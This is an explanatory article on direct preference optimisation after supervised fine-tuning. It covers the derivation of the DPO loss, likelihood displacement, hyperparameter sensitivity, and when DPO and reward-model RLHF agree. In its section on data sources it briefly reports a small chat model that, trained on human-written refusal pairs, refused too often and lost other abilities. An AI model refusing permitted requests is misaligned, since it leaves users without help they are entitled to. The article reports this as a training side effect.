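# Direct preference optimisation after supervised fine-tuning: its effect on instruction-conditioned helpfulness, and how it compares with reward-model RLHF

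## The training stages, and what conditional helpfulness means

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT. Both methods come late in training, once a model can already predict text and respond to instructions, and both start from the same kind of data. RLHF in its usual form trains a second network, the reward model, to score answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to the judgements with a classification loss.

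### From predicting text to answering

A pretrained language model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, so when given a question it may carry on writing instead of answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produces George W. Bush's name, then continues through the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling act and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives the name, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops. The base model could already supply the fact, but it had not learned to treat the prompt as a question to answer.

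Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies that habit. People, or nowadays often stronger models, write good answers to a set of instructions, and the model trains to reproduce them. The objective is still next-token prediction. For an instruction $x$ and an example answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the language model treated as a probability distribution over answers given a prompt. The loss falls as the policy gives more probability to each token of the example. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe became the standard one, was trained at this stage on about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations from a team of about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

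SFT never shows the model a worse answer marked as worse. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) point out in *ORPO* that the SFT loss contains no penalty for the answers people reject. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred responses from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that pairs preferred and rejected dialogue responses. The probability of the rejected responses rose almost in step with that of the preferred ones, and sometimes ended up higher. This makes sense because the rejected responses are also fluent replies to the same messages in the same style, so learning the style makes both more likely. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the SFT loss lacks a penalty for rejected answers at any scale.

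Demonstrations also have a practical limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that tone, politeness and harmlessness are hard to capture in a single correct response, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of one prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many models. Someone asked who the South African president was, and one model replied "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. That answer was more up to date, but it was also longer and more careful in tone, and the label doesn't directly show which of these qualities led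 to the preference. The pair also doesn't establish that the chosen answer is the best one possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that preference supervision compares candidates without making one of them the unique target.

Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They consider this high for such a task, but any method for learning from pairs still has to handle a good deal of disagreement.

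The usual way to cope is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score $r(x, y)$, called its reward, and that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big),$$

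where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Only the difference matters. One could add any amount to the rewards of all the answers to a given prompt and every predicted preference would stay the same, so a reward of 2 under one prompt and a reward of 2 under another do not mean that the two answers are equally good.

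In RLHF a network learns to estimate these rewards. Developers typically take the SFT model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to make the observed choices probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one. After training, the reward model can score answers that no human has seen.

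The next step is to change the policy so that its answers earn more reward. Pushing on reward alone is risky, because the reward model is only reliable for answers that resemble those it has trained on, and a policy that wanders far enough will find nonsense that scores well. RLHF therefore sets a cost on wandering:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

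The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own answers. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after SFT. For a given prompt, the divergence is the average, over the policy's answers, of the log of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence counts against the reward, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model and a small one lets it move further away to increase reward.

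The algorithm most often used for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which runs in a loop. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected reward at each point in the answer. PPO makes tokens more probable where the answer did better than expected and less probable where it did worse, with a cap on the size of each update. The updated policy then writes new answers. This is called online training because the policy learns from what it currently produces. DPO in its basic form is offline. It trains on a fixed set of existing answers and needs neither a reward model nor a value model, as Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They suspect that the fixed set limits how much the policy can explore.

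Many recent recipes add a third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is right.

### Conditional helpfulness

Suppose a user asks how a vaccine works. The model also receives a system prompt, a standing instruction that the deployer places before the user's message. If the system prompt asks for a single sentence, a good answer might be "A vaccine shows your immune system a harmless version of a germ, so that it can fight the real one faster." If it asks for a full explanation that a school pupil could follow, a good answer would take several paragraphs and cover antibodies, memory cells and perhaps boosters. Each answer would fail under the other system prompt, even though it would be just as accurate and well written.

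Conditional helpfulness is helpfulness that follows the instruction in force and changes when that instruction changes. The phrase is a description, not an established technical term, but the idea is old by the field's standards. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that a helpful model should follow instructions and also infer what the user intends. Their main measure, however, was which answer labellers preferred overall. Labellers recorded separately, as a yes or no, whether an answer satisfied a constraint in the instruction.

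A prompt-independent change, by contrast, is a shift in behaviour that appears whatever the prompt asks for, with longer answers being a familiar example. Such a change can be helpful, since a model that makes up fewer facts is better under almost any instruction. But a model that has only learned to write longer answers will do better on the vaccine question under the second system prompt and worse under the first. If most of the prompts in an evaluation resemble the second, its average score goes up.

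There is reason to expect preference training to produce some of this, because the two answers in a pair share a prompt. Ordinary preference data therefore rarely shows the same answer winning under one instruction and losing under another, and a rule that ignores the prompt can still pick the chosen answer in many pairs. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a paper from Meta and New York University, used 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a dataset written and ranked by volunteers. The chosen answer was longer by at least ten words in 1,894 of them, and shorter in 1,083. Always picking the longer answer would get about 64% of those 2,977 pairs right.

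The same paper also shows how to build pairs for which the rule fails. When the chosen answer in a pair is the longer one, a word limit that falls between the two lengths can be added to the prompt. The longer answer then breaks the instruction and becomes the rejected one. If the training data includes both the original pair and the altered one, no rule that ignores the prompt can rank both correctly.

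The first question about DPO is whether applying it after SFT makes a model more helpful in the way the current instruction asks, or only makes its answers more pleasing whatever the instruction. The second is how it compares with RLHF through a learned reward model in quality, robustness and cost. Answering the second question does not settle the first, because both methods learn from the same preference pairs and may both fail to learn anything the pairs don't show.

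### What each measure can show

Much of the evidence on DPO consists of scores on AlpacaEval 2, which measures average preference. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the baseline scores 50% against itself.

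The judge rates longer answers higher. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, and its win rate fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. They then fitted a regression that splits each verdict into parts due to the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and recomputed the win rate with the length part set to zero. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the correlation with the model ranking from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

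That makes the length-controlled score a reasonable proxy for what people prefer on average. It is weak evidence about conditioning, because each request appears under only one instruction. The win rate could rise because the model follows each instruction more closely, or because of a single improvement that the judge prefers on most of the 805 requests.

IFEval comes closer to measuring conditional helpfulness. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts using 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as a word count, a forbidden word, a number of bullet points, or an answer entirely in lower case. The strict score counts an instruction as followed only if the answer passes as it stands. The loose score also accepts answers that pass once some markdown symbols, or the first or last line, are removed. Because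 no judge is involved, an appealing style does not raise the score.

Answer quality does not affect the IFEval score either. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words, and the program only counts the words, so an answer with the wrong name would pass. A model can also pass some items by habit. For example, one that always writes at length will meet every minimum word count. But no single habit satisfies all 25 kinds of instruction (one requires capitals throughout and another forbids them), so a large gain across the whole set is fair evidence that a model follows stated constraints better. Answer quality can improve without a matching improvement in following constraints. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared ways of picking a smaller, better set of SFT examples, and the gains on knowledge and answer-quality benchmarks did not carry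 over to IFEval, where training on the full dataset did best.

To measure conditioning directly, one has to hold the request fixed and vary the instruction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* does this for length. Its benchmark AlpacaEval-LI adds a word limit to 802 of the AlpacaEval requests, and an answer over the limit loses automatically. If the answer fits, a judge compares it with a baseline answer that also fits. The order of models changes a good deal:

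| Model | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2 (no limit, no length correction) | Win rate, AlpacaEval-LI | Answers over the limit, AlpacaEval-LI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 46.1% | 29.2% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 33.2% | 38.5% | 10.2% |

The two benchmarks use different baselines, so the percentages can't be compared across columns, but the rankings can. The models are from 2024, and their results matter here only because they show that the model whose answers people like best on average can be worse at doing what the prompt asks.

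Length is the easiest instruction to vary and to check. *PairPref* (2026) applies the same design to user preferences, which are less mechanical. Each item keeps a lasting user preference and a request fixed and changes only the situation. The model should let the preference guide its answer in one version and set it aside in the other. In one form of the test, the model chooses among the same four replies both times and is scored on whether its choice changes as it should.

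Tests of this kind are harder to run when a model does the judging, because judge models do not always take context into account either. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) gave models that predict preferences an added context that should have changed their verdicts, such as an instruction to give random ratings unrelated to the response. Added context generally improved the predictions, but sometimes a model ignored it completely and gave the same verdict it would have given without it. Such a model might have preferred the long vaccine answer under both system prompts.

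## How DPO changes a model

DPO and reward-model RLHF both aim to maximise expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. RLHF improves the policy by scoring its answers. Rafailov and colleagues instead took a known formula for the policy that maximises this objective and turned it into a loss on preference pairs.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum without changing which policy attains it:

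$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x, y)\right].$$

The two terms combine into the log of a single ratio, with $\pi(y \mid x)$ on top and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ underneath. The lower quantity doesn't generally sum to 1 over all answers, so it isn't a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum makes it one:

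$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

The remaining objective is to minimise $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives two answers 50% each, and the first earns one more unit of reward than the second. With a beta of 10 the optimal policy gives the first answer 52.5%, with a beta of 1 it gives 73%, and with a beta of 0.1 it gives more than 99.99%. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its reward.

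Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens alone. DPO gets around this by running the formula backwards. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

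The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so the same $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards, and it cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

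The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$. Each of the two terms inside $\sigma$ then becomes an implicit reward, which is beta times the difference between an answer's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model:

$$\hat{r}_\theta(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The implicit reward is positive when the policy gives an answer more probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives less. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under these rewards:

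$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution loses no generality. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, then every reward function has a policy whose implicit reward matches it, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt.

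For each pair, the loss uses four numbers, which are the log-probabilities of both answers under the policy and under the reference model. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The two reference numbers never change, so *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), for instance, computed them once for each pair and kept no second model during training.

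Every term in the loss is conditional on the prompt $x$, so a policy can learn to make an answer more likely under one instruction and less likely under another. But the loss doesn't require this. When most of the chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones, the policy can also lower the loss by making long answers more likely under every prompt.

### What a training step does

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which is

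$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second bracket is the direction that makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front weights each pair by the probability, according to the current implicit rewards, that a person would pick the rejected answer. At the start the policy and the reference model are identical, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Later, a pair has a weight of 0.88 if the rejected answer's implicit reward is higher by 2, and 0.12 if it is lower by 2. The updates therefore come mostly from pairs still in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could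 degenerate into producing useless text.

Suppose beta is 0.1 and, for one preference pair, the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of -40 and the rejected answer -35. The table lists two policies that training might produce.

| | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Implicit reward, chosen | Implicit reward, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
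| Reference model | -40 | -35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| First policy | -38 | -36 | 0.2 | -0.1 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Second policy | -44 | -45 | -0.4 | -1.0 | 0.6 | 0.437 |

The first policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2, making it about seven times as likely as before, and lowered that of the rejected answer by 1, as one would hope. Multiplying these changes by beta gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and -0.1. The margin between them is 0.3, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the chosen answer is $\sigma(0.3)$, or 57%, and the loss is $-\log 0.574 \approx 0.554$.

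Yet the first policy still gives the rejected answer a higher log-probability than the chosen one (-36 against -38). The loss compares changes from the reference model, so a pair can count as correctly ranked even when the policy gives the rejected answer more probability. This is common in practice. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a beta of 0.1. The implicit reward ranked the chosen answer higher in 71.8% of held-out pairs, but the policy itself gave it the higher probability in only 49.5%.

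### How the chosen answer can become less likely

The second policy has a lower DPO loss than the first, but the log-probability of its chosen answer has fallen from -40 to -44, making that answer about 55 times less likely than before training. The margin grew only because the log-probability of the rejected answer fell by more, 10 units. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement, where the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss.

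Probabilities sum to 1, so the probability that the two answers lose must go to other answers. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the answers that gain are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The benign case is easy to imagine for long answers. A log-probability of -36 is about one in four quadrillion, so the policy will practically never write either answer in the worked pair word for word. The update matters to a user through its effect on the answers that the policy does write.

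Razin and colleagues studied where the probability goes by training models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Each model first had a round of SFT on the preferred tokens. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but the tokens that gained were mostly harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most. They later found the same kind of reversal in a model trained to refuse unsafe requests.

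The proposed explanation is that displacement comes from similarity between the chosen and rejected answers. A language model represents tokens as vectors, and a DPO step on this pair pushes the output along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Because the two tokens have similar meanings, much of what they share cancels in the subtraction, and the remaining direction may have little to do with disagreement. Tokens that happen to lie along it gain probability, even if they mean the opposite of the chosen answer. For longer answers, the analysis uses the network's internal representations of the two texts, and the more alike these are, the more probability the chosen answer tends to lose. The experiment is artificial, since nobody trains a model on one prompt, but it shows that displacement can't only be a side effect of long answers or of conflicting examples in the training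 data.

Part of the fall may also come from running SFT on the chosen answers before DPO. *MaPPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, recounts an argument for this from later work by Rafailov and others. After SFT, the chosen answers are roughly typical of what the reference model writes. The average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference model's own answers equals $-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is never positive, so any change to the policy must lower the log-probability of such answers on average. This can't be the whole explanation either, because Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models that had skipped SFT.

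Halving the probability of the rejected answer widens the margin exactly as much as doubling that of the chosen one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that this makes the loss more sensitive to the rejected answer's probability. The rejected answer's log-probability can also fall without limit, while the chosen answer's cannot rise above 0.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the effect of DPO on a small model, Pythia 410M, trained on Anthropic's HH dialogues. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected answers by 26.35, so the margin between them grew by 14.45. Unrelated answers fell by 27.55, more than the rejected ones, while the output that was already most likely rose by 5.85. This shift of probability from nearly all other outputs to the most likely one is called the "squeezing effect". When Mouiche and Bahi weakened the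 downward push on rejected answers that had already become very unlikely, the log-probability of the chosen answers rose by a little over 1 instead of falling by about 12, although the margin grew by only about 8.5. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found a marked fall in the likelihood of chosen answers on test data as well, so the problem is not limited to the pairs used for training.

### Why DPO usually follows SFT

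In DPO, the SFT model is usually both the starting point and the reference model. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows that the optimal policy is a reweighted version of the reference model, so the SFT model needs to give good answers reasonable probability already. A pretrained model that tends to continue a question with more questions is therefore a poor choice for this role. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes DPO as a refinement on top of a strong SFT model.

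The effect of DPO depends as much on the preference pairs as on the model. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the SFT model generates both answers to each prompt and people choose between them. The labels therefore apply to the kind of text the model produces, and the updates act on it directly. Developers often use public datasets of answers from other models instead. If the SFT model behind a dataset isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference model. They did this with Pythia 2.8B before DPO training on the HH dialogues.

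Pairs that are far from the model's own writing cause two difficulties, the first of which is a lack of information. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that the DPO objective has no explicit gradient towards good answers that are missing from the pairs, and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise finds no preference signal for an answer that never appears in them. In a real network, training still changes the probabilities of such answers because all answers depend on the same parameters, but no label guides the change. If no pair contains a mistake the model tends to make, DPO can correct it only by luck or by generalising from other pairs.

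The other difficulty is squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that it is worst when the rejected answer was already very unlikely, which is typical of text from another source. Rejected answers sampled from the model itself usually start with higher probability, so pushing them down does less damage to other answers. For pairs from another source, the same work proposes making the rejected answers more likely before DPO begins. The evidence for this remedy is mixed. Mouiche and Bahi tried this kind of extended SFT on Pythia 410M, and unrelated answers fell less, but the chosen answers fell by 12.2 units, slightly more than without it. Iterative DPO instead collects fresh answers from the latest model in each round.

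*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of building preference pairs to teach Bilibili's 1.9-billion-parameter chat model to refuse unsafe requests. In the first, the chosen answer was a refusal written by a person, to which the SFT model assigned a low probability. Training on these pairs made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. In the second, the SFT model wrote the refusal itself, guided by a system prompt, and these side effects did not appear.

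Liu, Liu and Cohan dropped the reference model and trained Mistral only to give chosen answers more probability than rejected ones. The model's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 7.57 after SFT alone, 12.84 after training without a reference model, and 16.25 after DPO with the best beta. Answers from the model trained without a reference model were also more than twice as long as those from DPO. So in this test the reference model helped limit an increase in length that had little to do with the request.

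The reference model doesn't have to be the SFT model. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that using a better Mistral model, fine-tuned from the same base, as the reference raised the score further, to 20.25. With the much stronger Llama 3 70B Instruct as the reference, the score was only 15.37. Tülu 2 7B, which is based on Llama 2, instead did a little better with the Llama reference than with itself as the reference, and it scored below its own SFT model with the Mistral reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that the reference and the trained model need to be similar, though two models are not enough to establish which kind of similarity matters.

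### Choosing beta and the learning rate

Published runs use quite different settings. The table includes the setting that *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) found best for chat quality in one size of Qwen3, Alibaba's model family.

| Run | Model or task | Beta | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Default (summarisation in brackets) | 0.1 (0.5) | 1e-6 |
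| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B | 0.01 | 5e-7 |
| Li and colleagues | Index 1.9B | 0.1 | 1e-6 |
| *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* | Paraphrase detection | 0.2 | 5e-6 |
| Mahadik and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 0.01 | 4e-7 |

DPO training is short, and its learning rates are low even for fine-tuning. Li and colleagues went through their preference pairs once, and Ivison and colleagues three times. Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 1e-6 for DPO, a tenth of their rate for SFT.

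Some recipes report a beta that looks far larger. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* used 5.0 with OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but with a length-normalised form of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. For an answer of 200 tokens, a beta of 5 in this form has the same effect as 0.025 in the standard loss, so the two kinds of beta are not comparable. Length normalisation can also make a large difference to results. *Tulu 3* (2024) tried standard DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO, which uses no reference model, and only length-normalised DPO beat the starting checkpoint overall.

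Beta determines how far the policy must move before a pair stops having much influence. To reach a margin of 3, at which the predicted preference is 95%, the difference between the two log-ratios has to be 30 with a beta of 0.1, and 300 with a beta of 0.01. With a high beta the weights shrink early and the policy stays close to the SFT model, faults included. With a low one the pairs keep pushing until the policy is a long way off. Liu, Liu and Cohan measured the effect on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores:

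| Beta | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

The best value of beta is close to the values at which training fails. For Tülu 2 7B, a beta of 0.02 gave the best score, but halving it to 0.01 gave a score below the SFT model's. At low beta, the probabilities of a small set of tokens had changed, sometimes by a factor of more than 20,000. The KL term in the objective applies to whole answers and doesn't prevent such extreme changes in single tokens.

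The token that ends an answer lost more probability than any other common token. It lost more at lower values of beta, and answers generally became longer. This is a clear example of a change that does not depend on the prompt. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on Tülu 2, also found that DPO generally made answers longer.

The learning rate also matters, and its effect depends on beta. Mahadik and colleagues trained Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters across a grid of learning rates and beta values. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting beat the worst by about 295 Elo points, equivalent to winning 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's whole gain over SFT was only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point. They ran each setting once, so some of the differences will be noise, but the 295-point gap is unlikely to be noise alone.

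Good settings also failed to carry over between model sizes or datasets. Settings that did well on the two smallest models tended to do badly on the three larger ones, and vice versa. When Mahadik and colleagues switched to another preference dataset, the setting they had picked on the first came last of nine at both 8 and 14 billion parameters. *Camels in a Changing Climate* had reported that the same settings worked at every size up to 70 billion parameters. The two findings are compatible because the earlier one was that DPO improved each model, not that the settings were the best available for it.

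Mahadik and colleagues found almost no relation between the loss on held-out pairs and benchmark scores, so this loss is a poor basis for choosing settings. At 0.6 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest loss scored worst on chat benchmarks. This is partly because the loss depends directly on beta, but the relation was unreliable even among runs with the same beta. Another possible reason, illustrated by the worked pair, is that a policy can lower its loss while making the chosen answer less likely.

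This sensitivity affects comparisons between methods. ORPO, which trains on preference pairs without a reference model, had scored above Zephyr, a model trained with DPO, and so appeared to be the better method. Liu, Liu and Cohan report that Zephyr used a beta of 0.1. When they trained the same SFT model with a beta of 0.01, DPO scored 16.25 against ORPO's 14.7.

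## What theory says about when DPO and RLHF agree

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, DPO reaches the same optimum as RLHF. Several papers since 2024 have relaxed these assumptions one at a time, and some conclude that the equivalence often fails in practice. Most of their examples are tiny, with three answers or two tokens, so readers can check by hand what each example depends on.

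### The equivalence claim

Suppose that all of the following hold:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward $r^*$.
- The policy can represent the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and the reward model can represent $r^*$, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt.
- The reference model gives every answer some probability, and for each prompt the comparisons connect all the answers, either directly or through a chain of other answers.
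- There are enough labels to reveal the true preference rates, both methods use the same beta, and both reach the exact optimum of their objectives.

Then DPO and RLHF both produce $\pi^*$. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards predict the true preference rate for every pair in the data, which means that

$$\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_1) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_2) = r^*(x, y_1) - r^*(x, y_2)$$

for each of those pairs. The chains of comparisons extend this to any two answers, and because probabilities sum to 1, only one policy satisfies it. RLHF recovers the same reward differences in its reward model, and the formula for the optimal policy turns them into the same $\pi^*$.

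*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and RLHF have the same optima on any dataset, however scarce or patchy, if two conditions hold. The reward model must be able to represent exactly the set of reward functions that the policies express as implicit rewards, and the network must be able to represent the best-fitting policy. The optima match because both methods fit the same set of functions to the same labels by maximum likelihood, and writing those functions as policies instead of rewards doesn't change which one fits best. With poor data, the shared optimum may be a poor policy.

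### When preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy even when annotators have different preferences that no single reward function can describe, provided that both methods use the same beta. They agree because both fit the same Bradley-Terry likelihood to the pooled labels.

Suppose 60% of people prefer the short vaccine answer and 40% the long one, under the same prompt. In the best-fitting reward model, the short answer's reward is higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If the reference model gives each answer 50% of the time and beta is 0.1, DPO and RLHF both produce a policy that gives the short answer 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer the long answer almost never get it.

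Preferences among three answers can also form a cycle. For example, two thirds of people may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No reward function fits all three preferences. If each pair comes up equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, and both DPO and RLHF leave the reference model unchanged.

### Coverage, and the answer with zero probability

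Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that any policy RLHF can reach by fitting a reward model to a dataset also minimises the DPO loss on that dataset. They also argue that the reverse is false, since some minimisers of the DPO loss are out of RLHF's reach. Their counterexample has three answers and one preference pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$:

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
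|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A DPO optimum | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. The loss reaches its minimum when $b$ is zero, for any positive $a$. DPO may therefore give 90% probability to $y_3$, an answer that nobody has judged and the reference model never generates. RLHF can't do this, because its optimum gives $y_3$ zero probability whenever the reference model does.

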